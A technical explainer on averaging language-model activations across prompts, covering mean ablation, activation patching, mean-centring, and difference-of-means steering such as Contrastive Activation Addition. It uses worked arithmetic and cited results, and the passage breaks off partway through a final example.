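# Averaging activations across prompts: what it keeps and what it throws away

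## What is averaged, and what the average is used for

Averaging activations is a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes on the inside. While a language model processes a prompt it produces a great many intermediate vectors, lists of numbers that researchers call activations. A researcher picks one place in the model, runs the model on perhaps a hundred prompts that have something in common, records the vector at that place each time, and takes the mean:

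ā = (1/n) · [a(p₁) + a(p₂) + … + a(pₙ)]

where a(p) is the activation on prompt p. The mean is a vector of the same length as the originals, so it fits back into the model wherever an ordinary activation would go. Most of its uses come from that.

The prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" gives two worked examples of a task and then a new word, and a competent model continues with "bad". The model has to infer the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning, and a prompt with a handful of examples is called a few-shot prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used antonym prompts like this one, along with prompts for some forty other simple tasks, to study GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Another antonym prompt might be "tall: short, wet: dry, early:", which should continue with "late". One might hope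 that averaging the activations over many such prompts keeps what they share, the antonym task, and removes what is specific to answers like "bad" and "late". Whether it does depends partly on where in the model one takes the average.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. A stack of layers then edits the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since, and which does no processing of its own. The vector is hundreds of numbers long in small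 models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones.

Each layer makes its additions through attention heads and through a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). For one layer of GPT-J, at one token position, the bookkeeping is

h′ = h + a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₆ + m

where h is the residual stream before the layer, a₁ to a₁₆ are the outputs of the layer's sixteen heads, and m is the output of the MLP. GPT-J has 28 such layers, hence 448 heads. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the antonym prompt the last position is the colon after "good", and that is where "bad" has to come out on top.

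Attention heads move information between positions. At the final colon, a head compares the vector there with the vector at each position up to and including it, and gives each position a weight; the weights add up to one. It also converts the vector at each position into a second vector, its value. The head's output is the weighted sum

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 0.45 of its weight on "cold", 0.40 on "slow" and 0.15 on "good". It then adds 0.45·v(cold) + 0.40·v(slow) + 0.15·v(good) to the residual stream at the colon. (The heads that mattered most across Todd and colleagues' tasks did concentrate on the example answers.) Elhage and colleagues stressed that which positions a head reads is entirely separable from what it copies from them, because different matrices govern the two. Both can change from prompt to prompt. The weights change because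 the comparison depends on the words present, and the values change because by the middle layers the vector at "cold" already contains some information about its context. Averaging z over many prompts mixes both kinds of variation.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

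Because every part of the model adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can replace a single head's output with another vector and run the rest of the model as usual.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Most of the field assumes that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, called a feature direction. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the familiar precedent from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". If "this is an antonym task" is such a direction, and every antonym prompt has it, then averaging is a sensible way to find it.

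The assumption has exceptions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, describes models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, which doesn't represent any day.

Most neurons do not stand for a single property. Many respond to several properties with no obvious connection, which is called polysemanticity. An essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions units in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, under two per cent. Some of the remaining neurons may have no describable pattern, so they can't all be counted as polysemantic.

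According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemanticity occurs because the model represents more features than the activation has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles and so overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network that represented five features in two dimensions when each feature was rarely active.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) notes that superposition inevitably produces polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a small network that multiplies x by y by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and taking the difference. One of its neurons fires when x is large and also when y is large, so it looks polysemantic.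 But the problem has two features and two dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a simple change of axes recovers clean features. Under superposition, no change of axes can do this because there are more features than axes.

The usual tool for pulling superposed features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z₁, z₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, plus a constant in most versions, where the d's are learned directions. Training minimises

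‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so the network pays for errors and pays again for using many directions at once. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer, and within a year Anthropic had pulled millions of features out of Claude 3 Sonnet.

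Researchers have not settled how far to trust such features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that a feature can be easy to label, or useful for controlling a model, without being a variable the model computes with. Some researchers also think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a model's circuits, the subsets of its parts that carry out particular tasks, involve few enough neurons to study directly.

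### Adding a mean, substituting it, patching it in

The simplest use of the vector ā is steering, which means adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. Todd and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token of their antonym prompts and added the result at layer 12 while GPT-J processed a single word with no examples. The model then produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

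More often, researchers also subtract a second mean, taken over prompts without the property of interest, to remove what both sets share. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used a variant of this to study backtracking, where a model drops one approach to a problem and tries another, in small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took the mean over passages where the model backtracked and subtracted the mean over their full dataset, which included those passages. Adding the resulting vector produced more backtracking and subtracting it produced less. This simple method compares well with newer tools. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a chosen language, where the difference of means scored 84.5 and a version built from sparse autoencoder features scored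 42.3. The two used different layers, however, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

A mean can also replace an activation. In an ablation, a researcher disables a component to see what the model can no longer do. Mean ablation does this by replacing the component's output with its average. The obvious alternative is to set the output to zero, but Mueller and colleagues object that zero has no special meaning inside a network, because a neuron's resting value may be far from zero and later layers then receive inputs they never met in training. The choice of prompts to average over affects what mean ablation removes. Suppose a head helps GPT-J complete the antonym prompt "good:". If its average comes from other antonym prompts, the replacement keeps whatever those prompts have in common and removes only what was particular to this one. If the average comes from general web text,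 most of the task information should be removed too. Both experiments count as mean ablation, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

The remaining use runs in the other direction, from a broken prompt towards a working one. Shuffle the answers in the example to get "hot: slow, fast: cold, good:". The pairs no longer follow a consistent rule, and the model becomes less likely to say "bad". Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on prompts like this, overwrote the output of one head with its mean from the intact prompts, and measured

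effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

For example, if the probability of "bad" rose from 0.10 to 0.16, this head's indirect effect would be 0.06. The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate variable, or mediator. Here, the head is the candidate mediator. The general technique of overwriting an activation with one stored from a different run is called activation patching. Papers use various names for it, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

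Mean ablation and mediation with a mean perform the same operation on the component, but in different runs. Ablation starts from a run that works and tests whether the component's normal output is necessary, whereas mediation starts from one that fails and tests whether the mean is enough to restore some of the behaviour. A head can pass one test and fail the other. When a researcher ablates a head, other heads sometimes compensate, as Mueller and colleagues point out, and a head that contributed in the intact model then appears to do nothing.

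### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Studies of this kind usually average twice, and the two averages are easy to confuse. The researcher first averages activations to get the vector ā, before intervening on the model. The researcher then intervenes once per prompt, gets a number from each run, such as the 0.06 above, and averages those numbers. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score attention heads this way. They take each head's mean output for each task, patch it into prompts with shuffled labels, and average the effects over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. For a model with GPT-J's 448 heads, that would take 1,657,600 patched runs to produce 448 scores.

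Averaging activations across prompts discards the differences between the individual vectors. Because the model is nonlinear, the effect of the average vector may not equal the average of the separate effects. For example, a neuron that sets negative inputs to zero outputs 2 on a prompt where its input is +2 and 0 on a prompt where its input is −2, so its average output is 1. If it is given the average input, which is 0, it outputs 0.

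Averaging effects leaves the vectors unchanged but discards how the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Suppose patching in ā raises the probability of the right answer by 0.30 on sixty prompts and lowers it by 0.45 on the other forty. The average effect is zero, even though the head matters on every prompt. Something similar occurs in real models. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models, some of the heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples work against the correct answer. It also reports that a group of heads that did so on one rule-following task supported correct answers on antonyms. A score averaged over both tasks could make those heads look unimportant.

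If the individual runs were kept, an average of effects can be undone by going back to them. When activations are averaged, the intervention itself uses the averaged vector, so no later analysis of the results can restore what averaging removed. How much this loss matters depends on how the model used the differences between prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) splits what a head adds on a given prompt into a part predicted by an average and a deviation from it, and treats the deviation as the computation specific to that context. In the antonym case, the mean over many prompts should not particularly favour "bad", yet GPT-J has some chance of producing it when given the mean and the single word "good". The later layers must then have worked out the antonym using "good" from the new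 prompt. The average kept enough to trigger the task in about a quarter of cases, but it remains unclear which parts of the model's computation on the original prompts survived in it.

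## The arithmetic of a mean: what cancels and what remains

Some of what survives averaging follows from arithmetic alone, whatever the model. For a set of prompts that share a task, write the activation on one prompt p as a sum of four vectors:

a(p) = m + t + s + e(p)

Here m is the overall mean, the average activation at this place in the model over ordinary text of all kinds. The vector t is what the task contributes. The vector s covers everything else that the prompts have in common on average, which for the antonym prompts includes short English words, colons and commas. The remainder e(p) is specific to the prompt, and by definition it averages to zero over all the prompts one might have drawn. Taking the mean of n prompts gives

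ā = m + t + s + (1/n)·[e(p₁) + … + e(pₙ)]

Averaging leaves the first three terms unchanged, while the last one shrinks as n grows. The average antonym activation therefore contains the antonym task, provided the model represents it the same way each time. It also contains the punctuation, which adding more prompts of the same kind won't remove. A researcher can estimate the sum m + t + s, but needs other sets of prompts to tell how much of it comes from the task.

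Properties also vary in strength. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prompt, plus a remainder. Averaging acts on each coefficient separately, so a property with coefficient 4 in a quarter of the prompts and 0 in the rest has the same coefficient in the mean as one with coefficient 1 in every prompt.

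*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter version with one feature, one constant offset and a noise vector. The mean tends towards feature plus offset if the noise vectors are independent and centred on zero. The second condition is more likely to fail. If most of the fantasy stories in a dataset take place in forests, for example, the forest part is not zero-mean noise, so it does not cancel.

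### Choosing what to subtract

The overall mean m is large. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) examined the deepest layer of Qwen3-0.6B and found that almost every token's activation had a positive cosine similarity with the mean direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

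The LessWrong post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) illustrates what happens if m stays in. It averages GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, multiplies each mean by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, and lists the top words. All three lists begin with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the mean over general training text, known as mean-centring, changes the fantasy list to words like "Elven" and "enchantment" and the science fiction list to words like "interstellar" and "asteroids".

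The sports list improved less. It now had "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which sound more like the prose of a sports story than like sport. In the post's notation, the original mean was sports + stories + centre, and mean-centring had removed only the centre. Subtracting the mean over stories of several genres gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

| Subtracted from the sports-story mean | What remains |
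|---|---|
| Nothing | sports + stories + centre |
| Mean of general text | sports + stories |
| Mean of stories in many genres | sports − the average genre |
| Mean of fantasy stories | sports − fantasy |

ojorgensen leaves out the "average genre" in the third row, which is fair only if the genres roughly cancel each other.

These word lists are anecdotal, as the post admits, but Jorgensen and colleagues later measured the effect on GPT-J. They averaged activations over few-shot prompts for six simple tasks, as Todd and colleagues had done, and added the result at layer 15. Accuracy was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% after they subtracted the mean activation over general text. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while antonyms improved only slightly. Subtracting this mean did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that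 it would help most where the offset was largest, but their measurements across layers did not support this.

The same arithmetic covers every choice of baseline. Subtracting the mean of one set from the mean of another gives

ā₊ − ā₋ = (t₊ − t₋) + (s₊ − s₋) + sampling noise

Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's removes the overall mean, along with anything else that has the same average in both sets. The result keeps every difference in averages, including those the researcher didn't have in mind.

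Matched opposite prompts give the closest baseline, because the two sets can share nearly all their wording. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) followed the same question once with the answer that fits a behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't, and recorded the activation at each answer. The question then contributes equally to both sides, so it cancels. But if the fitting answer were always "Yes", the difference would contain "Yes" minus "No" as well as the behaviour. Subtracting an opposite also adds the opposite's own content to the difference. "Love" minus "Hate" contains love and a negative amount of hate, and these need not be the same direction.

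When a concept has no obvious opposite, the full dataset can serve as the baseline. For 171 emotion words, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They took the model's mean activation for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Since every emotion had the same topics, the topics largely cancel. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) used eight emotions and compared each with the mean of the other seven. This looks like a different baseline, but for K equally weighted classes

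mean of one class − mean of all = ((K − 1)/K) · (mean of one class − mean of the others)

so the direction is identical and only the length changes, by a factor of 7/8 with eight emotions. The same reasoning applies to the backtracking vectors of Venhoff and colleagues, whose baseline included the backtracking passages themselves. If those passages made up a tenth of the data, the vector came out a tenth shorter than it would have been against the remainder, and pointed the same way.

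A third option is to subtract the mean over a list of neutral words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recorded Gemma3-27B's activation at the end of "Tell me about bread", did the same for 499 other concepts, and subtracted the mean over 100 unrelated common nouns from each. This removes the template and whatever is typical of nouns. The vector for bread keeps everything that sets bread apart from an average noun, including that it is a food and can be touched. Only the baseline is an average. The activation for bread comes from a single prompt, so its remainder e(p) stays in the vector in full.

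How badly an unintended difference can contaminate a vector depends on the data. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced such a difference deliberately. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic group. They then subtracted the mean of all the class means from each concept's mean. With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length was topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to remove the topic direction, the score rose to 0.583, so the vector had still contained the concept. The subtraction would have cancelled the topic component if every class had leaned towards the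 topic equally.

Few researchers have labels for every possible confound, so Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation, and removed those directions from their emotion vectors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that this step removed 18% of the vectors' variance in Gemma 2 27B. Some of that variance may have been signal, since *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns that the same procedure can discard information about sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues also think some confounds from the dataset probably remain afterward.

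### How much the prompts have in common

Two sets of vectors can have the same mean when one set is nearly identical throughout and the other points all over the place. The common share measures the difference. For vectors v₁ to vₙ with mean v̄,

R = ‖v̄‖² / [(1/n)·(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖vₙ‖²)]

The average squared length of the vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their average squared distance from the mean. R is therefore the fraction of the average squared length that the mean accounts for, and 1 − R is the fraction that averaging discards.

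For raw activations, R is almost meaningless because of the overall mean, m. In an invented example, m has a squared length of 90, the task and other shared properties together contribute 4, the remainders contribute 6 on average, and all of these are at right angles to one another. Then R = 94/100. Subtracting m lowers it to 4/10. The first figure makes the prompts look nearly interchangeable, but most of what they share is common to all text.

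It makes more sense to compute R on the activation differences d₁ to dₙ of single prompt pairs. Scale each to length 1 and let c be their directional agreement, the average cosine between each difference and the mean d̄. Because the differences have length 1, the cosine of dᵢ with d̄ is dᵢ·d̄/‖d̄‖, and averaging over i gives

c = (d̄·d̄)/‖d̄‖ = ‖d̄‖

The denominator of R is now 1, so R = ‖d̄‖² = c². Because the cosine is squared, the common share can be much smaller than the cosine itself. An average cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of the squared length unexplained, and an average cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a common share of 0.04.

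Without the rescaling, longer differences count for more and the relation is only approximate. One can still measure the disagreement from the lengths, as Braun does by dividing the length of each difference by the length of the mean. A typical ratio near 1 means that the differences point in nearly the same direction. With R = 0.04, the differences are typically five times as long as their mean.

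R also depends on how the researcher paired the prompts. Shuffling the pairs does not change d̄, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But as Braun points out, it does change how well the individual differences agree with d̄. If a positive prompt about cooking is paired with a negative prompt about tax, their difference also reflects the change of topic, which lowers the agreement even though the final vector is the same.

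### Stable averages of prompts that disagree

With a finite sample, the remainders do not cancel completely. Suppose the differences have length 1 and population common share R. Each is then a common vector μ of squared length R plus a remainder whose squared length averages 1 − R. If the prompts are independent, the mean of n remainders has an expected squared length of (1 − R)/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions this leftover noise is usually close to a right angle with μ, so

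cosine(sample mean, μ) ≈ √R / √(R + (1 − R)/n) = 1 / √(1 + (1 − R)/(nR))

For R = 0.04, the ratio (1 − R)/R is 24. With n prompt pairs, 1/√(1 + 24/n) is about 0.54 for n = 10 and about 0.98 for n = 500.

| Prompt pairs averaged | Cosine with μ if R = 0.04 | Cosine with μ if R = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A stable average is not evidence that the model represents the property consistently across prompts. With five hundred pairs, a researcher who repeated the experiment with new prompts would get nearly the same vector. But in the first column, each single difference still has a cosine of about 0.2 with that vector, so only about 4% of its squared length lies along it. Adding more pairs improves the estimate of μ but does not make the individual differences more alike.

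To test convergence, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, then compared it with the means of random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, the overlap raises the cosines slightly. With this overlap, a common share of just 0.04 would give cosines of 0.92 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Some behaviours may have had a much higher share, but these cosines do not require it. Even differences with no common direction would give a cosine of 0.45 with 100 pairs, because the subset contains a fifth of the reference data.

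How fast the average settles with few prompts is more informative. In the table, the two columns differ by 0.34 at ten pairs and by almost nothing at five hundred.

Small samples cause two further problems. The first is that measuring R on the prompts that produced the mean overestimates it, because each difference is compared with a mean that includes it. The expected measured value for n pairs is R + (1 − R)/n. With a true R of 0.04 and ten pairs, that is about 0.14, and the apparent agreement is 0.37 instead of 0.2. Comparing new prompts with the old mean avoids this inflation, but noise in the old mean lowers the cosine below 0.2.

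Leftover noise also makes the mean too long, so a long difference vector from a handful of prompts may be mostly noise. In the example, the mean's expected squared length is 0.136 at ten pairs and 0.042 at five hundred, so its length falls by nearly half while its direction improves. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank and steering improved as the number of contrastive examples grew.

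### Spread, correlations and clusters

Averaging loses some information no matter how many prompts are included, and the simplest example is how much activations vary between prompts. A head that always adds 1 along some direction has the same mean as a head that adds 5 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half.

*Cities of Signals* (Nunes, 2026), a research note on financial forecasts whose algebra applies to any vectors, gives an extreme case. Two sets of unit vectors, matched one to one, can have an average cosine of 0.985 although their means point 120 degrees apart. Each matched pair shares a large component, which points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the other half. This component cancels in both means, leaving vectors of length 0.1, with 1% of the original squared length. Steering methods often rescale such vectors to a standard length, which makes the tiny difference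 between them look large.

Averaging also removes correlations between parts of the model. For example, suppose two heads each add +1 or −1 along their own direction, equally often. On one set of prompts their signs always match, and on another they are always opposite. Both heads average to zero on both sets, so nobody could tell the sets apart from these means. But a later neuron that fires only when both heads are positive would fire on half of the first set and none of the second.

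Averaging has the clearest practical consequences when activations form clusters. Suppose half the activations are (1, 4) and the other half are (1, −4), where the first number represents a property they all share and the second depends on the kind of prompt. The mean is (1, 0), which is 4 units away from every actual activation. The cosine of each activation with the mean is 1/√17, or 0.24, and the common share is 1/17. If the two clusters were two ways of doing the same task, the average would correspond to neither. The same problem arises when the days of the week are arranged on a circle.

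Something similar happens in models that process images. *MAST* (2026) grouped the activations for each of four visual tasks into five clusters, computed a steering direction for every cluster, and compared these directions with the one from the global mean. The average cosine was 0.65 for counting objects, 0.58 for spatial relations, 0.42 for judging distance and 0.36 for judging depth. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, the global mean also landed in an empty region between clusters. The cosines are better evidence than the maps, because in a space with thousands of dimensions the mean is nearly always in an empty region, whether or not the activations form clusters. With R = 0.04 and unit vectors, the mean has a length of 0.2 and lies about 0.98 away from a typical vector in the set. Clusters are real if averaging within each one gives a noticeably better summary than the global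 mean does.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) used a nonlinear method to compute a separate steering displacement for each input to a language model, aiming to make the model more willing to accept correction. The distribution of cosines between these displacements and the global mean difference had several peaks. *IDEEA* (2026) addresses the same concern, that one fixed direction can push too far on some inputs and not far enough on others, by choosing among directions between cluster means.

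### Averages and nonlinear layers

An average passes through a linear operation unchanged. The residual stream is a sum, so its mean at any layer is exactly the mean token vector plus the mean output of everything before that layer. An MLP block is not linear, so its average output generally differs from its output on the average input, as with the neuron that received +2 and −2. This discrepancy is the Jensen gap, named after Jensen's inequality. For a function f,

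gap = (average of f(a) over prompts) − f(ā)

For f(x) = x² and inputs of 1 and 5, the average of the squares is 13 and the square of the average is 9. The gap of 4 equals the variance of the inputs. For other smooth functions, when the spread is small, the gap is roughly half the function's curvature at the mean times the variance. The gap therefore depends on the spread of the activations, which averaging discards. A neuron that sets negative inputs to zero has no gap if its input has the same sign on every prompt. A gap appears when the input is positive on some prompts and negative on others, so that the neuron is active on only some of them.

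Transformers contain another nonlinear step. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. If that length is 1, the shared property in the two clusters above has strength 1/√17, or about 0.24, on a real prompt after rescaling, because the other component takes up most of the length. The mean (1, 0) has no other component, so its shared property has strength 1. A block that receives the mean in place of a real activation therefore gets the shared property at about four times its normal strength, and gets no information about what distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

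### Which tokens, and in what order

The mean also depends on choices about data collection, such as token position, which researchers often make without much discussion. Todd and colleagues took activations at the final colon of each few-shot prompt. The emotion in a story isn't confined to one token, so Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over every token from the fiftieth onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. This dilutes the signal. When they applied the finished vectors to the original stories, the response was strongest at the passages that express or imply the emotion and weaker elsewhere. If a third of the tokens carry a property at strength 3 and the others don't carry it, the average contains it at strength 1.

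The order of averaging also affects how much each prompt counts. Pooling all tokens from a 10-token prompt and a 90-token prompt gives the longer one nine times the weight. Averaging within each prompt first, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, gives the two equal weight. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR system* (2026), on speech recognition, averages over each speaker's utterances before averaging over speakers, so that a few people with many recordings do not dominate the group average.

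Very large individual values need particular care. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of the activation vector can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these entries occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values were nearly the same whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same phenomenon in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the activations at such tokens point in almost the same direction for different inputs and stay stable through the middle layers.

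Measures based on squared length are very sensitive to a single very large entry. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size about 1. The large entry makes up 99.6% of the squared length, and two activations that share it have a cosine near 1 even if their other entries are unrelated. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) proves that, similarly, a single direction comes to dominate the whole set of activations in a prompt as one token's activation outgrows the rest.

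Averaging over tokens can also turn a constant into a spurious difference. If the first token always has the value 1,000 in some dimension and later tokens have roughly zero, the mean is about 20 for a 50-token prompt and 10 for a 100-token prompt. Subtracting the mean of a set of 100-token prompts from that of a set of 50-token prompts then leaves a difference of about 10, which reflects only the lengths of the texts. Comparing activations at the first token alone would cancel the constant. Starting the average at the fiftieth token excludes the first token, and usually the first full stop as well.

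*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts the original test, in which setting massive activations to zero severely impaired the model, but setting them to their mean over many inputs caused no significant harm. These activations vary so little from prompt to prompt that the mean is close to the right value every time.

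## Difference in means as a steering direction

The standard method for steering with a difference of means is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

### The recipe

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which fits the behaviour of interest. One question, for instance, tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. If the behaviour is corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, A is the fitting answer. The researcher makes two copies of the question, ends one with "A" and the other with "B", and runs the model on both. At one chosen layer, the researcher records the residual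 stream at the position of the answer letter, the only place where the two copies differ. Subtracting the second activation from the first and averaging over n questions gives

v = (1/n) · [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

where + marks the copy with the fitting answer. On a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer,

h′ = h + α·v

at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length, so α = 1 is an equally large push for each.

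Collecting the plus terms and the minus terms separately turns the formula into

v = ā⁺ − ā⁻

so the mean of the paired differences is the difference of the two means. Because both sets contain the same questions, the questions cancel exactly, even in a small sample.

The answer letters cancel only if A and B match the behaviour equally often. If A matches it in 60% of the questions, v contains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the difference between an "A" activation and a "B" activation. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer always separated by letter, and also separated by behaviour from about a third of the way through the layers.

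They chose the layer by trying all of them and measuring the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13B model. A vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, but the effect fell steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had used the relevant information by then.

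In the 13B model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised it to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, had a much smaller effect. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

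Panickssery and colleagues tested steered models on a two-option version of the MMLU knowledge test, where a pure guess scores 0.50. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, removing nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. They concluded that steering did little harm to general knowledge, but this drop suggests the harm can be larger.

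### When two classes have the same mean

One reason to expect the difference in means to be a good direction comes from work on erasing concepts from activations. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an activation x, where w is a direction and b a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the score. Such losses include cross-entropy, which researchers normally use to train classifiers.

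If true and false statements have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can get a lower average loss than a constant guess, provided the loss is convex. Because the classifier's score is linear, the average score of the true statements is the score of their mean activation. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each true statement's score with that average can't raise the average loss, and the same holds for the false statements. Since the two means are equal, every statement then has the same score, which is equivalent to a constant guess.

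Conversely, if the mean true and mean false activations differ, some linear classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant score. Let δ be the mean true activation minus the mean false one. Adding a very small positive multiple of δ·x to the best constant score makes true statements score slightly higher than false ones on average, which lowers the loss.

The result applies to loss, but not necessarily to accuracy. Suppose the true statements have values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and the false ones have values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 75% of the statements correctly. A classifier trained with cross-entropy wouldn't learn this threshold, because the two confident mistakes would add at least as much loss as the six correct answers remove.

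The means also don't capture differences in covariance or shape, as with the two heads whose signs always match on one set of prompts and never on the other. CAA would produce a zero vector from those two sets. Similarly, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a nonlinear classifier can often recover a concept after a linear method has erased it. They instead train an encoder to produce output that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that output and a concept label. They steer by changing the label. Their guarantee of complete erasure requires perfect reconstruction and exact independence, which training on finite data doesn't ensure.

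### Reading a concept and writing it

Even when the means differ, the direction that best separates two classes may not be the difference between their means. Consider an invented model with two-dimensional activations:

x₁ = T + 0.8·s + 0.6·e
x₂ = s

T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s is the statement's sentiment, and e is unrelated noise. Both s and e have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and of T. The mean activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference in means is δ = (2, 0).
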